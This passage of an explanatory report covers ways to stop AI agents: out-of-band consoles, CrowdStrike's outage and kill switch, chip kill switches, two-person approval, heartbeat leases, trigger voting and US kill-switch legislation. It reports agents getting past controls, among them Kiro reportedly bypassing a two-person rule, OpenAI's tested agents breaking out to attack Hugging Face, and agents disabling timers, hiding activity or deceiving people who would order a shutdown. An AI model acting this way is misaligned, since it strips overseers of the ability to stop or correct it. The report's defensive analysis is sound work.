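| Full console that always works | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Full console that works in 40% of emergencies | $40,000 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |
| Power cut only, works in 90% of emergencies | $27,000 | $5,000 | $22,000 |
| Full console, connected only when needed, always works | $85,000 | $2,500 | $82,500 |

The disconnected console looks like the best option, but its advantage is probably smaller than this. An intruder might cause an emergency to get the cable connected, so abuse could be more likely while the console is live. Disconnecting the BMC from the network also doesn't stop an agent from reaching it through the server's internal connection. Even if the console worked in only 40% of emergencies, this arrangement would still come out $31,500 ahead.

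The 0.5% is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody publishes a reliable yearly rate at which intruders abuse management equipment. If the true figure were 1%, the always-connected console would at best break even. Averages also don't show how bad the worst year could be. Losing $10 million would close a firm of a dozen people, while a large company might accept a small chance of that loss in return for a good average.

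### One update and 8.5 million computers

The damage from a mistake or a theft also depends on how many machines one channel can reach. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers with a single faulty update.

CrowdStrike's monitoring program, called a sensor, runs in the core of Windows, and CrowdStrike often sends it new instructions on what kinds of attack to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty set of instructions at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because many of the devices were in businesses that run critical services.

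The new instructions required the sensor to examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor tried to read the missing item, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows. The program meant to check the instructions was also written for 21 items, so it let them through. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they accepted any value in the 21st place.

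CrowdStrike had released this type of instruction four times that spring without trouble, and it cites those successes as one reason it went ahead in July. Two years earlier, Rogers had made a similar error with its risk ratings.

CrowdStrike already had two protections that would have limited the damage. It released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither covered the instructions, which were meant to reach every customer quickly because new attacks spread quickly. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the instructions in stages and lets customers choose when and where to accept them. A customer who waits a day is safer from a bad update but is exposed for that day to the attacks the update was meant to catch.

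Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not revive the ones that had crashed. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* notes that the workaround required someone to repair each crashed device by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. By July 29, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors back online.

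CrowdStrike's channel was powerful enough to crash all these machines, but it was in-band and needed a working copy of Windows to repair them. An out-of-band channel could have helped. In *Remediate CrowdStrike Falcon® update issue on Windows systems with Intel vPro® technology*, a guide posted on Intel's forum, DavidO_Intel describes how to make the repair through Intel's remote management tools.

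Newman and Ashley (2025), in *How Modern Manageability Reduces Downtime and Financial Risk*, illustrate how remote repair could speed recovery with two fictional airlines that suffer the same kind of crash. The airline that has enabled Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT) repairs 95% of its devices within seven hours. The other sends technicians to each site, repairs 10% in the first day and takes two weeks to recover fully. Newman and Ashley wrote the paper for Intel and made up the airlines, so these figures are not evidence of how much time AMT saves. It is plausible that AMT speeds recovery, since nobody has to travel.

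But a company that had switched AMT on for every PC would also have been more exposed to the login flaw that Intel disclosed in 2017.

### CrowdStrike's AI kill switch

In September 2026, a CrowdStrike executive told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch for rogue AI agents, at least not in the form customers might expect. The company announced one on November 3.

News reports differ on what CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch can do. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from restarting and cut off its network access. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the only control available at launch blocks an agent's access to its AI model at a gateway between the two. CrowdStrike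 plans to add termination on the computer running the agent but has given no date.

CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, supports the narrower account. It describes cutting off chosen models and providers at the gateway, and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". For now, a customer who wants to stop one misbehaving agent may have to cut off other agents that use the same model.

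The version on sale is fairly safe. An intruder who took it over could interrupt a company's AI services but wouldn't gain control of the company's computers through the switch. However, it stops little. It doesn't stop an agent that reaches its model by a route outside the gateway, or a script that an agent has already started.

Terminating agents on the computer would fix much of this, but the channel would need more power. CrowdStrike's software can do it because it already runs inside the operating system, which is also why its 2024 update did so much harm. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its software is on hundreds of millions of devices. The software would also be in-band for an agent with administrator rights on the same computer, so customers would need to know whether such an agent could switch it off.

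According to the announcement, an authorized administrator triggers each stop and the system records it. That should confine a mistaken order to one customer. A faulty update to the switch could still affect every customer at once. CrowdStrike can reduce that risk by releasing updates in stages, as it now does with its other instructions. Stop orders can't go out in stages, because an agent could keep spreading through the network while later groups of machines wait for the order. The company therefore needs to change the switch slowly and test it thoroughly in advance, so that a customer can use it on every machine at once.

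Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the product "an emergency brake, not a rewind button" in comments that Slashdot reproduces. Kaushik said its value depends on how fast someone detects the problem, which systems it covers, and whether the agent or the security software has been compromised. CrowdStrike's customers have had it for only a month, which is too short to judge it by results.

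### Should the switch be in the chip?

Some US policymakers want to put controls into the chips that run AI models. A switch in the hardware could work even if the chips' owner refused to cooperate or had lost control of the software. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, strongly opposes the idea.

The argument became public in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator alleged the chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The regulator attributed the claim to "US AI experts". At the same time, US policymakers were considering hardware tracking or disabling features, partly to enforce limits on chip exports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

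Nvidia answered both governments in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese, which says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company objects to controls that someone could use to disable a chip without its owner's knowledge or consent. It points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centers. It calls built-in controls permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, since an owner can't remove a fault in the hardware.

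Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s with built-in access for investigators. The example supports Nvidia only partly, because the chip's best-known flaw, which the researcher Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users evade the government's access rather than letting strangers in. The flaw still shows that a hardware control can fail at its purpose after the chips have been made.

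Supporters of hardware controls argue that they are harder to remove than software controls. An operator can delete a software switch, and an agent with enough permissions may be able to as well, but neither can easily alter a chip. Because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, a government could enforce a requirement at the factory more easily than it could inspect every data center. Hardware could also help enforce export rules after a chip has left the country.

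Some proposals call for something other than a remote off switch. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to verify their location. Researchers have also suggested chips that need a new digital license periodically and slow down or stop without one. An intruder could do much less with a chip that only reports its location than with one that obeys shutdown orders, though owners may still object to the tracking.

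Feldgoise and colleagues note that emergency shutdown systems are already standard in refineries and chemical plants. This is a good reason to want some way of stopping a dangerous AI system, but a weaker reason to build it into the chip. A refinery's operator controls its shutdown system, which stops only that refinery, whereas a manufacturer or a government would control the switch in a chip, and the same key might work on millions of chips.

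Nvidia's case is strongest against that last design. In terms of the earlier calculation, the damage from a stolen key would have no obvious upper limit, so the chance of theft would have to be extraordinarily small. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because Chinese customers are unlikely to buy chips that they think Washington can turn off. The argument is much weaker against a switch that the chip's owner controls. Most servers that contain Nvidia's chips already have such a switch, because their BMC can cut the power.

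None of this would help the small firm much. Its agent's model runs on chips in the provider's data center, and the provider can refuse the agent's requests without disabling any chips.

### Two people to approve

Operators can keep a powerful channel and make it harder to abuse by requiring two people to approve its use. The channel opens only after one person enters a request and a second accepts it, so a thief with one stolen password can't open it.

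Suppose each person's login at the example company has a 0.5% chance of being stolen and misused in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets both logins is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, and the expected loss from abuse falls from $50,000 a year to $250. The actual saving would be smaller because real thefts are seldom independent. The two people may use the same login service or fall for the same fraudulent email.

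Requiring two people to open the channel can delay its use. If each person independently answers an emergency call within ten minutes 80% of the time, both will do so only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of emergencies, the channel stays closed for more than ten minutes, long enough for an agent that issues a command every ten seconds to issue 60 of them.

Naming five people and letting any two approve raises the chance that at least two will answer within ten minutes to about 99%. But a thief could then target any of ten pairs instead of one, which raises the chance of abuse to about one in 4,000 and the expected loss to $2,500. That is still a twentieth of the expected loss with a single login, and two-of-five approval is probably the better choice for most companies.

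The rule can differ by action. Stopping an agent by mistake usually wastes a few hours of work, whereas opening a full console to the wrong person can lead to the loss of everything on the server. So one person should normally be able to stop the agent, but two should have to agree before anyone opens the console or restarts the agent. OpenAI's plan after its 2026 incident similarly specifies who can pause an activity and who can approve its return. A hospital whose agent runs the prescription system might reasonably require two people even for a stop, because a mistaken stop there is also dangerous.

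Operators need to write these rules down before an emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) criticizes lawmakers' kill-switch proposals for leaving unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. A company can answer these three questions for its own server on one page.

Something outside the agent's control also has to enforce the two-person rule. Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly got past such a rule in 2025. If an agent administers the system that collects the approvals, it may be able to supply both itself or change the rule to require only one.

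The small firm can do this without any software. The owner leaves the BMC's cable unplugged from the management switch and keeps the BMC's password. A colleague in the office then has to plug in the cable before the owner can log in to the console from home. While the cable is out, an intruder on the server also can't use the BMC to reach the rest of the management network. At 3 a.m. nobody is in the office to plug it in, so the owner would have to cut the server's power at the strip and leave the repair until morning.

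## Should an agent stop when it loses contact with its operators?

The owner of the small firm can cut the server's power from home only if the order reaches the power strip. If any part of that connection has failed, the agent keeps running. Operators can reverse that default by letting the agent run only while it keeps receiving permission, so that an agent that cuts off its owner also loses its permission to run.

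Suppose the firm's agent deletes the route to the owner's home at 14:00, and its permission lasts at most 40 seconds. By 14:01 it has stopped, probably before the owner notices. The router is still broken, so the owner needs a console or settings that revert by themselves to restore the connection. If the settings revert at 14:10, the agent can receive permission again, so it should stay stopped until a person restarts it.

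### Heartbeats, leases and watchdog timers

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals, usually to show operators that a machine is still working. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed format for agents' status reports, recommends that an agent send heartbeats from its main work loop, because a separate part of the program could keep sending them after the work had frozen. It also recommends that the heartbeats include a counter that rises as the work advances.

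To control an agent, heartbeats must go from the operator to the agent and carry the operator's permission. Buyers should check which kind of heartbeat a product offers. In OpenClaw, the software behind Summer Yue's runaway inbox agent, "heartbeat" means a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes to work unprompted, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026).

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes permission heartbeats for a lead agent that has started many helper agents. Every ten seconds, the lead agent signs a message containing the current time and sends it to the helpers. A helper attaches the newest message it has to each request. The service that receives the request checks the signature and refuses the request if the message is more than 30 seconds old. This check needs only the service's own clock and a stored key,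 so it works even when the login service is unreachable. When the operator shuts down the lead agent, the messages stop, and every helper loses access within about 40 seconds.

A lease is a permission with an end time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 to keep copies of files consistent when a machine holding one of them disappeared. For an agent, the operator's system might grant access until 14:10 and start a timer. If the operator renews the lease before then, the timer restarts. Otherwise, access ends without anyone having to send an order. A short-lived login token is a kind of lease, but agents commonly renew their own tokens, and a lease can stop an agent only if renewing it requires something the agent doesn't have.

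Leases can also expire after a certain amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chip licenses that would expire after a set number of operations. An operator could similarly give an agent 50 commands at a time, which would limit a fast agent more tightly than a time limit would. A command limit would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where one command deleted the database.

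A hardware watchdog timer is a countdown circuit that a computer's software resets every few seconds. If the software freezes, the count reaches zero and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts its power, without help from the operating system. Many servers have one in their baseboard management controller (BMC). A watchdog normally won't stop a misbehaving agent, because the server is still working and keeps resetting the count. To stop the agent when contact is lost, the resets would have to come from the operator.

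### Where the timer has to be

The timer must be somewhere the agent can't renew, change or disable it. The agent has administrator rights on the firm's server and router, which rules out the most convenient places.

| Where the timer runs | Can the firm's agent defeat it? | What ends when the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| In the software that runs the agent | Yes | The agent's session, but not always the action under way |
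| In another program on the server | Yes | The agent's process |
| In the server's own watchdog circuit | Usually, because software on the server can reset it | Everything on the server |
| In a gateway on a separate machine | No, if the agent has no way to administer that machine | New requests through the gateway |
| In a small controller on the server's power line | No, if the agent has no way to administer the controller | Everything on the server |

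A timer in the agent's own software can fail even if the agent doesn't tamper with it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran small scripted tests on six widely used frameworks for building agents. In some, an action still took effect after the framework had reported a timeout or a cancellation. One framework rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action is meant to pass through. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't block an action that bypasses it.

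The firm's strongest option is the controller, which could be a small computer on the management network that holds a power switch closed while permission keeps arriving. If the permission stops or the controller breaks, the switch opens and the server turns off. The controller needs its own clock, because a clock that is behind delays the shutdown. When Deochake set a service's clock back 30 seconds, the service accepted old permission for 70 seconds instead of 40. The permission also needs to be signed with a key that the agent can't read.

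In Deochake's design, the lead agent signs the permission for its helpers, which assumes that the operator can stop the lead agent. If that agent administers the machine it runs on, it could break the controls the operator needs to stop it. The firm should send the permission from a rented machine that the agent can't access, and give the owner a button to stop sending it.

An automatic sender keeps sending heartbeats while the owner is asleep or in the hospital, so the heartbeats show that a stop order could get through, but they don't show that anyone is watching. The owner could put the sender on a daily lease and renew it by hand each morning. The agent would then also stop if the owner forgot about it, but a well-behaved agent would stop too on the first day of a vacation if the owner didn't renew the lease.

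### Tests on agents

Researchers have published few tests of these designs on working agents, and Deochake's is the most direct. In it, five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, kept using tools after the operator killed their lead agent. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds and still had nearly an hour of access left. With heartbeats set to expire within 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. At their combined rate of about four calls a second, they could have made up to 160 calls under the 40-second limit that Deochake recommends.

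In another test, Deochake told an agent to ignore login errors and carry on. The model tried to continue, and the service refused all ten attempts. This is good evidence that the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but weaker evidence about an agent that attacks the mechanism, because the guarantee doesn't apply if anyone obtains the lead agent's signing key. Deochake works for SentinelOne, a security company, and ran most of the experiments on one workstation.

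Letting permission expire, like revoking it, doesn't stop work that other services have already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026) ran scripted tests of this in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. A scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and after permission was withdrawn at its source. It failed only when the receiving service had also put up a barrier. When a service can't show whether any work remains, Zhu and Wang would report the result as indeterminate and never count a timeout as a successful stop.

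These experiments mostly measure whether an agent's actions still get through. They give operators little guidance on what a stop does to half-finished work.

### Which state is safe?

Factories and chemical plants are usually designed to stop when they lose power or a signal. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a fail-safe design as one that reaches and stays in a safe state when it loses the energy that activates it. For example, electricity can hold a fuel valve open against a spring, so a power cut or a broken wire closes the valve. The safety controller in Rockwell Automation's *De-Energize to Trip systems* likewise sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault.

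Some dangers require the opposite design. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* explains that engineers first work out which action would make a process safe, then how to trigger it. If the action is to inject a chemical that slows a reaction, the equipment needs power to do so.

Much of an administrator's work is like that second process. Suppose the firm's agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 500, and its permission lapses after twelve batches. The new database now has 6,000 records, the old one has 4,000, and the program that takes orders reads only one of them. A database can usually undo an unfinished batch by itself, but it won't undo the twelve finished ones. An agent that has changed the server's address but not yet the router's settings may leave the whole office without its files. Cutting the power doesn't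 fix either problem, because a person or program still has to finish or reverse the job.

Restarting the agent from a saved state doesn't necessarily help. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring an agent generally doesn't undo changes to databases, mailboxes and payment systems. Khan found frameworks that repeated an action when they resumed after a pause, which could pay an invoice twice.

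The EU's AI Act calls for a way to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but it doesn't specify what that state is for an agent halfway through a migration. The operator has to decide, ideally for each type of job and before the job starts. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, recommends writing down responses to defined scenarios and automating their enforcement. Losing contact is an obvious scenario to include.

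The response can fall between carrying on as normal and shutting down completely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing and pausing an agent to isolating and finally terminating it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes six kinds of interruption instead of a choice between allowing and denying, and describes clean reversal as the hardest part to build.

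At the firm, the gateway could switch the agent to read-only access once the agent had gone 40 seconds without permission. The agent could still look at logs but couldn't change anything through the gateway. If a migration was already under way, the gateway could allow another five minutes for steps the owner had approved in advance. After ten minutes, the controller would cut the power. At one command every ten seconds, the agent could run 30 commands in those five minutes. That risk is reasonable if the agent has made a mistake but not if an intruder is controlling it, so the gateway should accept only the approved steps.

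It is better to arrange the work so that a stop does no harm. If the agent copies all 10,000 records and the ordering program keeps using the originals until someone has checked the copies, a stop after twelve batches only delays the job. Many jobs, though not all, can be arranged this way.

Other programs may also depend on the agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, Lu wants a trusted replacement to take over first. If a timer stops the agent at 3 a.m., the operator has no chance to do either, so they have to prepare both in advance.

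A rule that suits one machine can also do damage when every machine follows it at once. In 2021, Facebook's name servers withdrew themselves from the internet when they lost their connection to the company's backbone, which made the outage worse. ThousandEyes suspects that the backbone's centralized design created a single point of failure. A company with 300 agents and one source of heartbeats would have a similar weakness. If a network fault cut off that source, all 300 agents would stop together, including any that were repairing the fault.

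### The cost of false stops

Data centers have long experience with a stop that is too easy to trigger. Many have an emergency power-off button that cuts power to a whole room, mainly to protect people. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with a button at each exit, under a protective cover. The location makes sense in a fire, but IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure* (2017) notes that people sometimes mistake the power-off button for the one that opens the door.

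Mission Critical Magazine's *Avoid Data Center Downtime Due to Human Error* lists mistakes with emergency power-off buttons among the most consistent human errors in data centers. Good figures are harder to find. *Tips on Avoiding Emergency Power Off Disconnects in a Data Center* (2012), a blog post, relays a survey of 453 people responsible for US data centers, of whom 95% had experienced an unplanned outage in the previous two years. Of those, 51% had at least one outage caused by an accidental emergency power-off or human error. The survey combined the two causes, so the share due to the buttons alone is unknown. Total Uptime's *EPO* names fires and accidental use of the button as the two biggest causes of downtime in the most redundant data centers, but that is a vendor's claim and deserves some caution.

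BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* cites a 2025 report in which more than half of respondents said their latest significant outage cost more than $100,000, and 20% said it cost more than $1 million.

Data centers have responded by adding covers and labels to the button. Since 2011, the US electrical code has also let them put it outside the equipment room. These measures reduce accidents, but a button in another room takes longer to reach in an emergency.

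An agent that depends on heartbeats can stop because messages get lost. In Deochake's simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when one heartbeat in ten went missing. An agent loses permission only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which should happen about 0.01% of the time at that loss rate, so most of the refusals probably involved agents that hadn't yet received their first heartbeat. Once running, an agent can tolerate a good deal of random loss.

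Real connections tend to fail for minutes at a time, and 40 seconds of silence would freeze every agent in Deochake's design. Sending permission over two routes, such as the firm's office line and its cellular link, helps if the two rarely fail together. (If the office line fails completely, the agent loses its model anyway, so a false stop costs less than it seems.)

Operators can also make permission last longer. A ten-minute lease survives most short interruptions but lets a misbehaving agent carry on for up to ten minutes. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests making licenses for AI chips last for days, so that the chips' owners have time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site. It also warns that destroying every copy of the licensing keys would cause a false stop that permanently disables the chips.

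Anyone who can block the permission can also stop the agent. A small firm can probably tolerate this, but a hospital might not. A firm whose agent stops every week for no reason will also be tempted to lengthen the lease to a month or turn the timer off.

### Letting several triggers vote

Operators can reduce false stops by requiring more than one sign of trouble. The firm might watch for three signs: the agent's permission has lapsed, a monitor at the gateway has flagged a dangerous command, and a program on a rented machine can no longer log in the way the owner does.

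Suppose each trigger has a 0.01 chance of failing to fire in an emergency and a 0.01 chance of firing wrongly in any given week. Suppose also that the triggers fail independently. If either of two triggers can stop the agent, a stop fails only when both miss the emergency:

Missed stop = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

False stop = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02

If both must agree, the figures swap. The system misses about 2% of emergencies, but false stops almost disappear. If any two of three can stop the agent, both kinds of error require at least two triggers to be wrong:

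3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

To compare the rules, suppose a larger company has one emergency a year and loses $100,000 from each false stop and $10 million from each missed stop. These figures are invented, although the $100,000 is in line with the outage costs that BRG reports.

| Rule for stopping | Missed stops per emergency | False stops per week | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
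| One trigger alone | 0.01 | 0.01 | $152,000 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 | $104,000 |
| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 | $200,000 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | $4,500 |

Two out of three wins easily here only because the calculation treats the triggers as independent. At the firm, two of them rely on an internet connection, so one fault on the office line could set off both. If a tenth of each trigger's errors come from a cause that affects all three, the 0.0003 rises to about 0.0012 and the yearly cost to about $19,000. That is still the best result in the table, but the advantage shrinks as the triggers share more causes of error.

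Monitors that use AI may share weaknesses without their operators realizing it. Lu warns that supervisors can rely on the same wrong information or overlook the same risk, so their agreement doesn't establish that an action is safe. Two monitors built on the same model are one example. Lu also wouldn't wait for the supervisors to agree before stopping any activity that could affect real people or systems outside a test.

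The operator must also decide what to do when a trigger breaks. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* explains that an industrial plant can either keep running with other safeguards while someone repairs the part, or shut down, with the fault counting as a vote to stop. If two of three triggers must vote to stop the agent, counting a broken one as a vote lets either of the other two stop it, so the weekly chance of a false stop rises to 2%. If the operator ignores the broken trigger, both of the others must agree, and the chance of missing an emergency rises to 2%.

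As with backup channels, these probabilities don't apply to an agent or an intruder that sets out to silence the triggers. It has to silence two of them under the two-out-of-three rule, and all three if any one can stop the agent. The firm can get some of the benefit of each rule by choosing between them according to how much harm a mistaken stop would do. Any one trigger could switch the agent to read-only access, which is easy to reverse, while cutting the server's power would take two triggers or the owner's order.

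## Who can stop an agent beyond the operator's own machines?

A switched power strip or an expired permission stops an agent only on equipment its operator controls. An agent's victims can't reach that equipment, as Hugging Face found when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Model developers, cloud providers, data centers, network carriers and power companies can each cut off something an agent needs. Some lawmakers now want the largest AI companies to keep a shutdown switch ready and use it when the government orders them to.

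### Who holds which switch?

The company that can stop an agent is often not the one that built it. In a guide for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control of a switch its "intervention owner". Most owners can act narrowly or broadly. A network carrier could block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data center could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

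The right way to stop an agent depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the model's provider can restrict the criminal's access. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to act together. Whoever orders the stop has to find out where the incident is coming from, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it, and know how to contact the company that can carry it out.

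In their October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who can act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Model developer or the agent's operator | Nobody is watching closely, or the agent hides its activity |
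| 2. Disconnect the agent or revoke its logins | Model developer or cloud provider | The agent has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Model developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data center | The company that runs it | The company refuses, is unreachable or has been compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges and data centers | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
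| 6. Cut the grid power | Power company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent is using machines abroad |

Most of these switches would do little for the small firm whose agent runs its server and router. The model provider's switch is the most useful, and the owner should find out in advance how to reach the provider at night and how to prove that the account is theirs. Without a requirement for proof, a stranger could stop the firm's work by phoning the provider and asking it to suspend the account.

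### Could the US government cut the power?

If an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity, according to Colgan and colleagues. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to seek a court order, which could overcome a data center's refusal but would take time.

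The finding is about lawful action in a fairly ordinary emergency. The paper acknowledges that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm has licensed a model, customized it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a shared data center. The license lets the model's developer limit what the firm builds and sells, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's logins, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

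In that case, the first three steps of the ladder have failed before anyone considers the power supply. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable agent could cause several such failures at once by deceiving or pressuring the people who would order a shutdown. As with backup channels, six steps offer much less protection than six independent ones would if the same agent can interfere with most of them.

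Officials would also have to find the building that houses the agent's model. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites could run one, and those sites are smaller and less visible.

Even a lawful order to the power company might not stop the agent, because data centers have batteries and backup generators, commonly with enough fuel for a day or more. Someone would have to shut down the generators too, which is normally the job of the company that runs the data center. If that company had already refused to help, officials would still have to persuade or compel it. Cutting all power to a shared site would also shut down its other customers.

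Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The criticism is fair for the last three steps, but a bill in Congress is more specific about the first three.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would apply to companies that offer others access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and brings in at least $500 million a year.

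Such a company would need to be able to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. DHS would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

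DHS could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. DHS would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Unintended conduct by a model would count if it killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. Some conduct would count even if it did no damage, such as sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that the model's developer or operator had not intended.

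A company that received an order would have to notify its users where practicable and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Of the four things a stop needs (path, authority, effect and confirmation), the bill is strongest on confirmation. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so that complying would not destroy evidence or prevent a restart.

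The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million would owe a full year's revenue after defying an order for 25 days. But a company earning $20 billion a year from its models would take in about $55 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than shutting everything down. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

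The bill may not cover the OpenAI incident, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to that incident. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents broke out. But OpenAI's responders had their first warnings while the activity was still inside the company's network, when DHS might have had no power to issue an order. The bill's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed what had happened, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover the incident.

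The bill would also not cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown example unless that firm earned $500 million from the technology. It might cover the model's developer, but the developer could not stop the customized agent. DHS could change the definitions each year, although it would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

Congress has not passed the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants it passed in the lame-duck session, before the next Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it.

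Other proposals are less developed or have a broader purpose. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for corporate risk managers, describes an outline of the SAFE AI Act that Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released on November 19. The act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The post points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify an order. The Kill Switch Act is better in this respect because officials could at least check its death and damage thresholds against evidence.

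### California's plan

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived the idea two years later. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, directed a state agency to advise by November 16 on whether it would be feasible and effective to require a kill switch and have an independent organization continually verify that it works. The order does not itself require a switch.

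Four outside experts advised the agency. One of them, former White House official Jason Goldman, said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that whether a model can be reliably shut down is one of the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

The state released the recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state could use this power if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers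 of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

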